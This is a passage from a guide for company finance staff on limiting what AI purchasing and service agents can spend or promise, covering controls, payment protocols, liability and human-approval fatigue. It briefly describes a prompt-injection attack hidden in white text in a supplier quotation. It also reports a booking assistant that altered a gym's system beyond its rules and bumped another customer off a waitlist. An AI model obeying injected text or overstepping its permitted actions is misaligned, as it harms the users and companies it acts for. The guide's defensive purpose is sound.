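### Searching from the money outwards

A good way to find AI systems that can commit the company is to list the accounts and credentials they need to do so, then check who or what uses each one. A credential is anything another system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, a card number or an access key. The IT department probably has a list of AI projects, but this search is better because the list contains only what people have declared.

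The IT department at the hypothetical manufacturer lists three AI systems: the purchasing agent, the customer-service agent and the office assistant. The finance chief puts this list aside and asks for five other records.

- The bank mandates name the people who can release payments from each account, and the bank's log records who released what. According to the log, the treasury manager released payments at 3 a.m. on two Sundays. She had given her login to an AI tool that matches payments to invoices.
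- The card statements, sorted by merchant, include 400 small charges for advertising in one month. An employee in marketing had let an agent bid for advertising space.
- The electronic signature service has fourteen users, and one of them is called "Contracts". A sales manager created it so that an agent could send out renewal agreements.
- Eleven access keys can create orders in the ordering software. (An access key lets one program use another without a person logging in.) One belongs to a forecasting tool that only needs to read stock levels.
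- The supplier ledger, filtered for invoices without a purchase order, contains six software subscriptions that began as free trials.

The finance chief now knows of four AI systems that can commit money but were missing from the IT department's list, and of six unexplained subscriptions. Every unexplained entry needs an owner. If nobody claims an access key within a week, the IT department can check that no production line depends on it, then disable it and see who reports a problem.

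Finance records don't show promises made to customers or the terms of free services, so the company also needs a list of every AI system that can send messages outside the company or fill in website forms.

### Agents that employees set up themselves

An employee can create a new route in a few minutes without requesting a new credential. If she installs an AI tool in her browser, the tool can use the websites where she is already logged in, and both the supplier's and the manufacturer's records will show her name on whatever it orders.

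An employee can connect an agent to her accounts and forget about it. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without knowing her password. She approves the connection once, and the application receives a token that it uses for access from then on. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel of the University of the Cumberlands points out that such a token may still permit a purchase weeks later, even if the user has just told the agent only to look, not to buy. The lists of applications connected to the company's email and software accounts are therefore a good place to look for undeclared agents.

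On 1 May, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running. Systems should deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. An undeclared agent would then be blocked the first time it sought access, even if the company had not found it.

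The registry works only on agents that identify themselves, and an agent using an employee's open session looks the same as the employee. The company can watch for signs such as orders placed faster than anyone can type, but this is a detective control and catches orders only after they are placed. To prevent them, the company can set its ordering software to require a fresh confirmation on the employee's phone before each purchase. Some employees will still find a way round this, so it also helps to offer them a properly limited agent quickly, which gives them less reason to build their own.

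### The routes and their controls

The table uses the hypothetical manufacturer's job titles. The manufacturer has detective controls, such as the daily check of unreviewed orders, in addition to the controls in the table.

| Route | Preventive control | Who operates it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payments | The agent can prepare a payment, but a second person must release it, and only to an approved payee | Treasury; the bank enforces it | One person holds both logins, or the release codes go to a mailbox that the agent can read |
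| Company cards | A single-use card number with a fixed amount, merchant and expiry date | The card administrator in finance; the card issuer enforces it | The card limits the payment, but the contract behind it requires more |
| Purchase orders | The ordering software refuses anything outside the agent's entry in the delegation of authority | The systems administrator in finance | Someone raises a limit and forgets to restore it, or the agent orders by email |
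| Electronic signatures | The agent can draft a contract, but only a person's login can sign it | The company secretary | An employee leaves a signing session open, or saves a signature in a template |
| Online terms accepted by a click | Only named employees may sign up for services, and the AI tools' browsers block sign-up and checkout pages | The IT department | The service is free, or the employee uses a private email address |
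| Customer promises and refunds | The refund tool calculates the amount from the order record and refuses any other figure | The head of customer service | The agent promises in conversation what the tool would refuse to pay |
| Metered cloud services | A hard quota that stops the service | The cloud administrator | The "budget" only sends a warning, or usage figures arrive hours late |
| Supplier bank details | The agent cannot edit them; one employee telephones the supplier and another approves the change | Accounts payable | The employee rings the number in the fraudulent email |
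| Agents that employees set up | Systems refuse unregistered agents and unapproved connected applications | IT security | The agent works through the employee's own login |

**Release by a second person** is strongest when the bank enforces it, because an administrator can switch off a rule that exists only in the company's accounting software. Release controls stop theft, duplicate payments and payments to the wrong account, but they prevent a commitment only when the company commits itself by paying, as with a non-refundable deposit. Refusing to release $24,000 for the mistaken bearing order would not cancel the order, and the manufacturer would still owe the money and be late in paying it.

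An approved-payee list is only as secure as the procedure for changing it. Suppose a fraudster posing as the manufacturer's bearing supplier writes to say that its bank account has changed, and the agent updates the record. The supplier's name is still on the list, so the next $24,000 payment passes every approval and goes to the fraudster. The manufacturer still owes the real supplier $24,000. An employee could probably have prevented this by calling the supplier on the number in the contract.

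**A single-use card** with a $500 limit works well for a single purchase, because the office assistant cannot charge more than that to it. But if the assistant uses the card for the subscription described earlier, which costs $500 a month for at least twelve months, the first charge goes through, the second fails, and the company still owes $5,500.

**Drafts that only a person can sign** still let the agent fill in the names on a contract, compare its terms with the approved ones and put it in someone's queue. The signing service should require a second proof of identity from that person each time, such as a code on their phone, because a password can end up in a file the agent can read.

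### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a control

Writing "Never place an order above $25,000" in an agent's prompt, the text that tells it what to do, is the easiest way to set a limit, but it doesn't enforce one. The agent's language model processes this instruction along with all its other input, including suppliers' emails and web pages, and generates a response that fits all of it. No step in that process compares the order total with $25,000 and stops the order if it is higher.

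The agent will usually follow its instructions, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". Outsiders can also add instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a supplier could put a line in a quotation, in white type on a white page, stating that the customer has raised the agent's limit to $50,000. The agent would read this line even though an employee would not see it.

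Better models make such failures rarer. Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research told Fortune (2026) that most work on trustworthy AI tries to reduce the probability of failure, which is essential, but that "probability is not a guarantee". If the hypothetical manufacturer's agent followed an instruction 99.9% of the time, and the instruction applied to each of its 50,000 orders a year, the manufacturer should expect about 50 failures annually. A dishonest supplier would also try to cause a failure on the largest order he could get.

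An instruction also covers only what its author thought of. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user in Australia asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Few people would think to tell a booking assistant not to interfere with other customers. That instruction would have been unnecessary if the booking system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings.

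A director can test any limit by asking whether it would hold if the agent tried to break it. A limit set in the ordering software would hold as long as the agent cannot change the setting, but one written in the prompt might not. A second AI model that checks every order would catch some failures, but it can make mistakes, and injected text may fool it too. Instructions are still worth writing because an agent that mostly follows them will seldom reach the software limit, so staff can take each blocked order seriously.

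### Separate identities and a way to stop the agent

Each agent needs its own credentials. If the purchasing agent shares a login with a buyer, nobody can tell which of them placed an order, and suspending the agent also locks out the buyer. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends giving each agent a separate cryptographic identity, with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

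Some systems check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts, and rely on the result until it stops. If an agent starts at eight and the finance chief lowers its limit at noon, the agent may keep the old limit until somebody restarts it. The agencies recommend checking authorization for every request.

The same problem affects the means of stopping an agent. A pause button in the agent's own software relies on that software to work properly, at a moment when the company has reason to doubt it. It may also miss sub-agents, which are further agents that some systems create to handle parts of a task. A reliable stop works on the systems that receive the agent's orders. At the hypothetical manufacturer, any buyer can press a button in a separate program, for which the agent has no login, and the program does four things:

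1. It disables the login PA-01 in the ordering software.
2. It cancels every key and token that the agent or its sub-agents already hold.
3. It holds any orders that are waiting to go to suppliers.
4. It asks the card issuer to block the agent's cards.

Cancelling the tokens is easy to overlook. If a token stayed valid for an hour after someone disabled the login, the fault described earlier could produce another 360 orders, one every ten seconds, after everyone thought the agent had stopped.

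### What CISA and its partners advise

The guidance is mostly about security, but one of its invented scenarios could describe the hypothetical manufacturer. An organisation uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, because these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

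Another scenario starts with a customer-support agent that only needs to look up account information. An attacker gets in through a third-party scheduling component and reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A list of systems that can pay refunds would have omitted the support agent. The search for routes therefore has to include systems that can reach a credential through another system.

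The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, among much else, that organisations:

- never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems;
- require a person's approval before any high-impact action, and have the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need it;
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges, or from passing on authority without an expiry time and a record;
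- keep agents from writing to the logs that record what they do;
- begin with low-risk tasks and extend the agent's freedom in steps.

These fit the arrangement in the specimen clause well, but two other pieces of advice are harder to apply. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions of moderate stakes together, with a person added when the stakes are high. Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt that this would work, because its "CEO" agent shared many of the shopkeeper agent's blind spots. A company that does this should at least use different models for the agents, and should not describe the agents' approval as human review.

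The guidance also states that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, that could rule out purchasing altogether, although the guidance sets no monetary limit for low risk. Reordering standard bearings from approved suppliers under a daily cap is arguably low-risk, but releasing bank payments is not. A company may depart from this advice, but a board can reasonably treat it as the default and ask any manager who wants to go further to explain why.

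### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

So far the manufacturer has enforced its limits inside its own systems and at its bank. When an agent buys from an online shop, the shop has no way of knowing those limits. Several technical standards are now meant to solve this and related problems. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) counts four major ones that emerged within a year, each at a different layer of the payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, handles permission by giving the shop and the payment companies signed evidence of what a person allowed the agent to buy.

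Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical manufacturer needs a replacement sensor that is out of stock everywhere. She wants an agent to buy one as soon as it appears. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The engineer describes what she needs, and the agent turns her request into conditions: one sensor, with either of two part numbers, from either of two shops, for at most $900, on a particular card, by Friday.
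2. A "trusted surface" shows her the conditions. This is a screen that must run on fixed code, without a language model. She proves her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and signs two linked permissions. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and where. The Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. Both are "open", since no particular purchase exists yet, and both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
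3. She goes home. A sensor appears at $860, the agent puts it in a cart, and the shop signs a record of the item and the price.
4. The agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate for that cart. Both versions contain a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the cart.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the card details, which may share them with the card network. The provider checks the amount, the shop and the card against the engineer's conditions, and issues a token that stands in for the card number.
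6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the cart against her conditions and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart.
7. The shop signs a receipt for the order and the processor signs one for the payment.

The protocol also has a direct mode, in which the engineer sees the finished cart and signs for exactly that purchase. Direct mode is prior review, and the autonomous mode above is standing approval. A shop can turn an autonomous purchase into a direct one by requiring her to approve the cart herself first.

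Each party sees only part of the purchase. The agent must show the shop only the conditions the shop needs to check this cart, so the shop sees its own name and the part number it is selling, but not the other shop or part number. The credential provider and the network see the shop, the amount and the card, but only the hash of the shopping list. The $900 maximum is in the Payment Mandate, which is meant for the payment companies. This is useful because a shop that knew the maximum could charge $899. But the token carrying the mandate to the processor passes through the shop, so a company should ask its provider whether the shop can read it.

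If the manufacturer later disputes the purchase, an investigator can collect both mandates and both receipts, recompute the hash and check the signatures. If everything matches, the records are good evidence of the conditions the engineer approved, the cart the shop offered and the purchase the agent made. They do not prove that the sensor was right for the machine. They also do not prove that the engineer had authority to spend $900 of the company's money, because none of the specification's conditions refers to a company's delegation of authority.

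Several details in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* matter to anyone who relies on the protocol as a control.

One permitted arrangement lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key after the user consents on the provider's screen. The signature then proves that the provider vouches for the user's consent, not that the user signed.

A user can set a total budget for repeated purchases, but someone has to track how much the agent has already spent under that permission. Each budget also covers only one permission. If ten employees each sign a $1,000 budget, they have allowed $10,000 in total, so the company still needs its own cumulative cap.

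The specification makes the shopping agent responsible for not using one permission for two different carts. A company should want the credential provider to enforce this too, for the same reason it should not rely on a prompt.

The documentation also defines the maximum for a single payment in whole cents, but its example value is "100.50". A programmer who confuses dollars with cents will set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

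AP2 is still being developed as a standard. Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent, when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for work on replacing passwords. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the alliance's announcement to 28 April. The alliance describes AP2 and a related Mastercard framework as "an initial foundation" for specifications it is still developing in a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. AP2's first version mainly supports cards, with bank transfers to follow. The hypothetical manufacturer buys its bearings on invoice, so for now the protocol would cover only an occasional sensor or subscription.

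### A record of authority does not say who bears the loss

Luitel illustrates the problem with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none of them connects the charge with the task. He credits AP2 with partly making that connection, since it can show the limits the user approved and the information each party received. But he notes in Stuff that AP2 does not specify who pays when a purchase goes wrong or how long to keep the records.

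FBT Gibbons' *When the AI purchase goes wrong* similarly points out that even if everyone agrees on who acted and with what authority, someone still has to absorb the loss.

This description of AP2 is fair, but what it describes may not be a fault. Contracts, card network rules and courts allocate losses, and a technical protocol could hardly replace them. According to its documentation, AP2 provides only evidence that helps payment networks establish liability. A director who hears of cryptographic proof of authorization may wrongly assume that it protects the company. If the $24,000 bearing order had gone through AP2, the records would have shown that the manufacturer allowed orders up to $25,000 and that the agent stayed within the limit, which would have helped the supplier enforce the order.

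The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, may improve the records. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects all the systems involved in a transaction. NIST's draft project on agent identity, from February, starts with agents that work inside an organisation. That would help the manufacturer control its purchasing agent, but not yet recognise an agent that a supplier or customer sends.

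### What the card networks offer businesses

Suresh, who leads work on agents' transactions at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that Visa, Mastercard and American Express have all launched frameworks for these transactions. She considers who bears the loss in a dispute "largely undecided". Worldpay has a commercial interest because it works with merchants on fraud and identity in such purchases, but her view matches that of the lawyers.

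The usual examples are consumer purchases. AP2's documentation describes an agent that waits for a pair of shoes to drop below $100. *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you* (Umoh, 2026) illustrates Agent Pay with a consumer who wants tickets within a set budget. A second Mastercard product, Agent Pay for Machines, lets automated systems transact with one another within defined parameters, which sounds closer to what a manufacturer needs. Umoh also describes an error that no budget would prevent, in which an agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong date. Mastercard's president, Ed McLaughlin, told her that part of the answer is to bring people back into the process so that they can refuse. For a company, that means having a person review a purchase before the agent makes it.

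The more practical product for businesses is probably the corporate card for agents described earlier.

The protections a finance chief has as a consumer may not extend to her company. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that US law lets a consumer dispute a credit card purchase if she did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss. Commercial payment orders and all wire transfers come under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. Under the Code, if a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat a payment order as the company's own, even if nobody at the company authorized it. A company that had given its AI agent the bank login would find it very hard to make the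 bank bear the loss.

A company may still be bound by a payment that a fraudster tricked its AI agent into making. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that such a payment may remain legally authorized, though its discussion concerns consumers.

Before issuing cards to AI agents, the finance chief should get written answers to four questions from the card issuer. Does the issuer check the card's spending limit before it approves a charge, or only report a breach afterwards? Can she restrict a card to one merchant? Which dispute rights apply to a commercial card? Who pays when an agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing?

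### Routes that a company can close and routes it can only narrow

If a route requires a credential, the company can close it by withholding that credential from the agent. An agent without a bank login cannot release a payment, even if it malfunctions or a fraudster deceives it. Nor can it sign contracts through the signature service, charge company cards or edit suppliers' bank details without the credentials for those tasks. The company also has to make sure that the agent cannot borrow a credential from an employee or find one in a file, which is ordinary security work that an auditor can check.

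Online terms are harder to control, because a free service may ask for only an email address. The manufacturer can block sign-up pages on its own computers and specify who may accept terms, but it cannot control an employee's private laptop.

Conversation is the hardest route to close. A customer-service agent needs no credential to write "we will refund you $300", since writing to customers is its job. Removing its refund tool stops the payment, but the customer still has the promise in writing, and the company may have to honour it if she reasonably believed that the agent was authorised to make it. The manufacturer can close this route only by taking the agent off customer conversations or having a person approve every message before it goes out. Otherwise it can only narrow the route, which it can do in several ways.

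- When a customer asks about money, the agent can be confined to a set of approved replies, with the ordering system filling in the amount.
- A filter can hold any other message that mentions a sum, a discount or a guarantee until an employee has read it. It will miss some promises, because "you won't be out of pocket" contains none of those words.
- A notice in the chat window can tell customers that a refund is valid only once they receive a confirmation with a reference number. Like the notice to suppliers about the purchasing agent's limit, it works only if the company sticks to it.

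In the earlier example, a faulty agent promised $300 each to 20 customers an hour, which came to $960,000 in a month of 160 working hours. If these measures stopped 95% of the promises, one an hour would still get through, and the month's total would be $48,000. The 95% is an assumption, and the manufacturer would have to measure its own figure. Some customers will also look for wording that the filter misses.

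If the purchasing agent has an email account, it can answer a supplier's offer with "yes, please go ahead". That reply may form a contract without passing through the ordering software, where all the limits are. The manufacturer should let the agent send orders only through that software, and have a human buyer send any email the agent drafts.

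## Making human approval effective

Many of the controls described so far rely on a person at the last step: a buyer releases the larger orders, a second employee releases a payment, and someone reads the customer-service agent's riskier messages. An approval record shows that someone with the right login clicked a button, but not that they examined what they approved.

Under the limits set earlier, a buyer at the hypothetical manufacturer reviews about 12 orders a day, or 3,000 a year. If 1% are faulty, she has 30 to catch. If she misses 10% of those, 3 get through and the log contains 27 refusals. If she misses half, 15 get through, worth about $170,000 at the average size of the orders she reviews, and the log contains 15 refusals. In either case, a reader could not tell from the log how many orders she should have refused.

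### Why a recorded approval may not be a review

The simplest reason human approval can fail is that reviewers get too many requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents work faster than people can check them. According to the paper, repeated requests wear down a reviewer's attention until she approves by reflex, and over time she may lose the skills she needs to judge the work. This can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

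A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error if all her information comes from the agent. In the case of the mistaken $24,000 bearing order, suppose the plant needs 2,100 bearings at $12 each and has 1,800 in one storeroom and 100 in another. The agent counts only the 100 and proposes to buy 2,000. Its approval request lists a stock of 100 and a requirement of 2,100. The arithmetic is correct, so a careful buyer who sees only this request will approve it. She needs the warehouse's own count to see that the plant is short of only 200.

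The approver may also have no incentive to refuse. If she holds back an order and a production line stops, the plant manager will call her within the hour, but if she approves too many bearings, they will sit on a shelf and probably nobody will ask who approved them.

Finally, people come to trust a machine that is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. A buyer who has approved 500 correct orders in a row has learned to see checking as a waste of time.

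### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but repaid the entire loan with its own money. Three people had approved the payment, and no AI was involved. The Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), bases its account largely on the trial judge's findings.

Citibank administered a $1.8bn loan that Revlon had taken out in 2016 and did not have to repay until 2023. Five lenders were exchanging their shares for part of a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders their interest to date. In Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and the principal, about $894m, would go to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

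Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the transaction. An employee of a contractor in India entered it, a team manager there checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. By default, the software sent the money out of the bank. To keep the principal in the bank, the user had to set three fields to the wash account, but the contractor's employee set only the one labelled "principal". All three people believed this was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning didn't state the amount, and the interest was supposed to leave.

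Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so the lenders had a strong incentive to keep the money. According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385m agreed to return it, while others refused to return more than $500m. In February 2021 the trial court let those who refused keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes allows a creditor to keep a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit set that judgment aside in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

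Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022) reports that Citigroup reached an agreement with the ten remaining lenders in December 2022. The lenders still had $504m then, according to American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*. Citigroup had noticed the mistaken payment within a day, but spent more than two years in litigation over it.

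The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment all checked that it matched their understanding of the software, and they all misunderstood the software in the same way. A better procedure would have required one of them to write down how much money was about to leave the bank. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so comparing that amount with the outgoing total would have exposed the error, even to an approver who knew nothing about the software's three fields.

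### Citigroup's $444bn order

In the second case, a trader approved their own order despite hundreds of warnings. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup's London brokerage. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning of 2 May 2022 almost minute by minute.

The trader wanted to sell $58m of European shares. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444bn, spread over 349 stocks.

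The trader checked the total, but only in one field. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was not working, so the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a single pop-up presented 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at once, so reading them all would have taken 40 screenfuls. The warning about the order's total value was only that the software could not calculate it without market data. The trader chose "Override soft warnings" over "Cancel all" without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the 711 were "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override. These removed $248bn of the order.

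A last box then correctly showed the remaining total, about $196bn, for the trader to confirm. The trader clicked "OK", although the total was about 3,400 times too large for a $58m sale.

Further controls stopped most of the remaining order, but Citigroup's software sold $1.4bn of shares before the trader cancelled it at 9:10. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m. The FCA fined the firm £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m.

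The pop-up was certainly bad, and both regulators criticised the firm for letting traders click through it. But the excess of warnings often blamed for this case doesn't fully explain it, because the last box contained one short, accurate total and also failed. By then the trader had seen the expected number and dismissed a screen full of warnings, and probably treated the confirmation as a formality. Better wording might have helped. Asking the trader to retype the intended value without seeing the first entry would probably have helped more, because the software could have compared the two.

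A hard limit on the total would have been the best protection. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA concludes that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one at $4bn eleven days after the incident. A company should not ask a reviewer to catch an error that software can block with certainty.

The monitoring teams did not catch the mistake in time either. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07 in a separate risk system, which showed the firm's actual position. Unlike the field the trader had checked first, this system did not depend on the missing price.

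### What tests of reviewers have found

Some of the best figures on approval fatigue come from programming agents, because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its plans so that an automated classifier decided which commands to block, instead of asking the user to approve each one.

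Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic says, so the figure does not show how many people approved without looking. A test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a developers' site that summarises Anthropic's results, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

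Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, so independent replication would be welcome. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is large, as is the fall from 17% to 5%.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. It infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands with little scrutiny. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with, but the difference still supports asking reviewers a few substantial questions rather than many small ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers it impossible to approve every action when an agent plans and acts across a long task. A purchasing agent might take 30 steps to prepare an order, but the buyer only needs to review the order.

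Showing people more of an agent's work does not reliably help them catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the answers of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. A company that chose its approval screen by asking its buyers which one they liked might well choose the new display.

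The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Approving should take more work than refusing, but many approval screens have one button to approve and a form to fill in to refuse.

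### How far the results apply to finance staff

A buyer or an accountant would probably do better than these participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for automation bias, and nine found it. Five of those nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three studies of experts doing a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

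The buyer also has a much lighter load than the testers. She sees 12 orders a day, knows the parts and has to work with the result. If the 13.6% figure applied to her, she would miss about 26 of the 30 faulty orders she sees each year, which seems far too pessimistic.

But expertise protects reviewers only partly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. The Citibank approvers and the Citigroup trader were professionals doing their ordinary work with very large sums. Faults may also be much rarer in real purchasing than in an experiment, which would give reviewers less reason to stay alert.

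The *International AI Safety Report* finds that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. None of the studies cited here tested buyers approving an AI agent's purchase orders, so a finance chief cannot take a miss rate from the literature and has to measure her own company's.

### Conditions for a real review

**The reviewer needs records that the agent did not write.** For the bearing order, these are the warehouse count, the production plan and the last price paid. The approval screen can show them together, but it should take them directly from the original systems. If the agent copies the figures onto the screen, the buyer is still reading the agent's version. The quotation should also come directly from the supplier's message, since the agent may have misread it.

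**The buyer also needs a specific question to answer.** A prompt that says only "Approve?" encourages her to say yes. The manufacturer could instead ask, "How many of these does the plant need by the delivery date, and how many does it have?" She enters both numbers before she sees the agent's quantity, and the software checks that quantity against them. This takes longer, but it makes her look at the stock record and leaves evidence that she did.

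**Reviewers need enough time**, and the most dangerous items should come first in the queue. Ten minutes is generous for an order of bearings, but a contract with new terms may need a day and a lawyer. In 2018 a Citigroup trading desk lost $2.7m after staff saw an alert too late, and the PRA notes that their monitoring screen did not rank alerts by size or urgency. If the buyer is ill, the orders should wait or go to a trained deputy. The handover at Citigroup shows that giving the work to someone who does not normally do it helps little.

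**The approver must be free to refuse.** Refusing should take no more clicks than approving, and managers should not judge her by how quickly she clears the queue. If the plant manager can overrule her, he should have to do it in writing, under his own name and within his own approval limit. The company could also let buyers place some orders without the agent, so that they stay able to work out what the plant needs.

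**Whoever set the task should not approve the result.** An engineer who asked the agent for a $6,000 pump already believes that the plant needs one. She can confirm that it is the right model, but someone else should approve the purchase. The person who wrote the agent's instructions should not approve it either, because they will tend to see a strange order as intended. People also should not be able to change the limits that restrict them. According to the PRA, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made 985 changes to one maximum-order limit between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required.

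### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faulty orders and their errors are independent, both will miss the same order only 1% of the time (10% × 10%). Of the manufacturer's 30 faulty orders a year, one reviewer would miss about three a year, while two would miss about one every three years. Adding a second reviewer therefore seems like a cheap way to prevent most of these errors.

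But independence is a strong assumption. What matters is how often the second reviewer misses a fault that the first has already missed:

share of faults that get through = first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the faults that the first missed

The faulty orders that one buyer misses are usually harder to spot, and the second buyer reads the same screen and may have had the same training. If the first buyer misses 10% of faulty orders and the second misses 60% of those, together they miss 6%, or about two faulty orders a year. At Citibank, the second and third people shared the first one's belief about the software, so adding a fourth person with the same belief would not have helped.

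People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. The first reviewer relies on the second to catch serious errors, while the second assumes that the first has done the detailed work.

The manufacturer can reduce this overlap by having the second reviewer decide before she sees the first one's answer, and by giving her different records. It could also have the reviewers check different things, with the buyer checking whether the plant needs the parts and a finance employee checking the price and terms. This catches more kinds of fault, but only one person looks for each kind, so the 10% × 10% calculation no longer applies.

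For routine orders, automatically comparing the order with the warehouse count is probably more useful than adding a second reviewer, who can get tired. For an unusual contract or a new supplier's bank details, having two people check against separate sources is worth the cost. The company should not count the automatic comparison as human review, even if it catches more errors than the reviewers do.

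### Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

A company can directly measure how many faulty orders a reviewer misses only by sending her some it knows are faulty. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation. Companies should evaluate human review of purchases in the same way, and this test is an inexpensive way to do so.

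1. A finance employee who does not report to the purchasing director writes five faulty requests a month. She bases them on real mistakes, such as a quantity ten times too high, a duplicate or an inflated price.
2. She puts them into the agent's queue at random times, so that they look like any other request. With about 250 genuine reviews a month, they make up 2% of the total.
3. The ordering software recognises a hidden test number and refuses to send the order to a supplier, even if the buyer approves it. Someone must prove that this block works before the first test.
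4. The buyer approves or refuses. She knows that the company runs tests, but not when.
5. The software tells her the result soon afterwards, and the finance employee records it by type of fault.

The test should cover as much of an order's real route as possible. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its controls one system at a time and never following a trade through all of them. At the manufacturer, a planted order should start where the agent's orders start and stop only at the last step before it reaches the supplier.

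After a year the results might look like this:

| Planted fault | Requests | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity far too high | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Duplicate of a recent order | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Price 15% above the last one paid | 20 | 9 | 45% |
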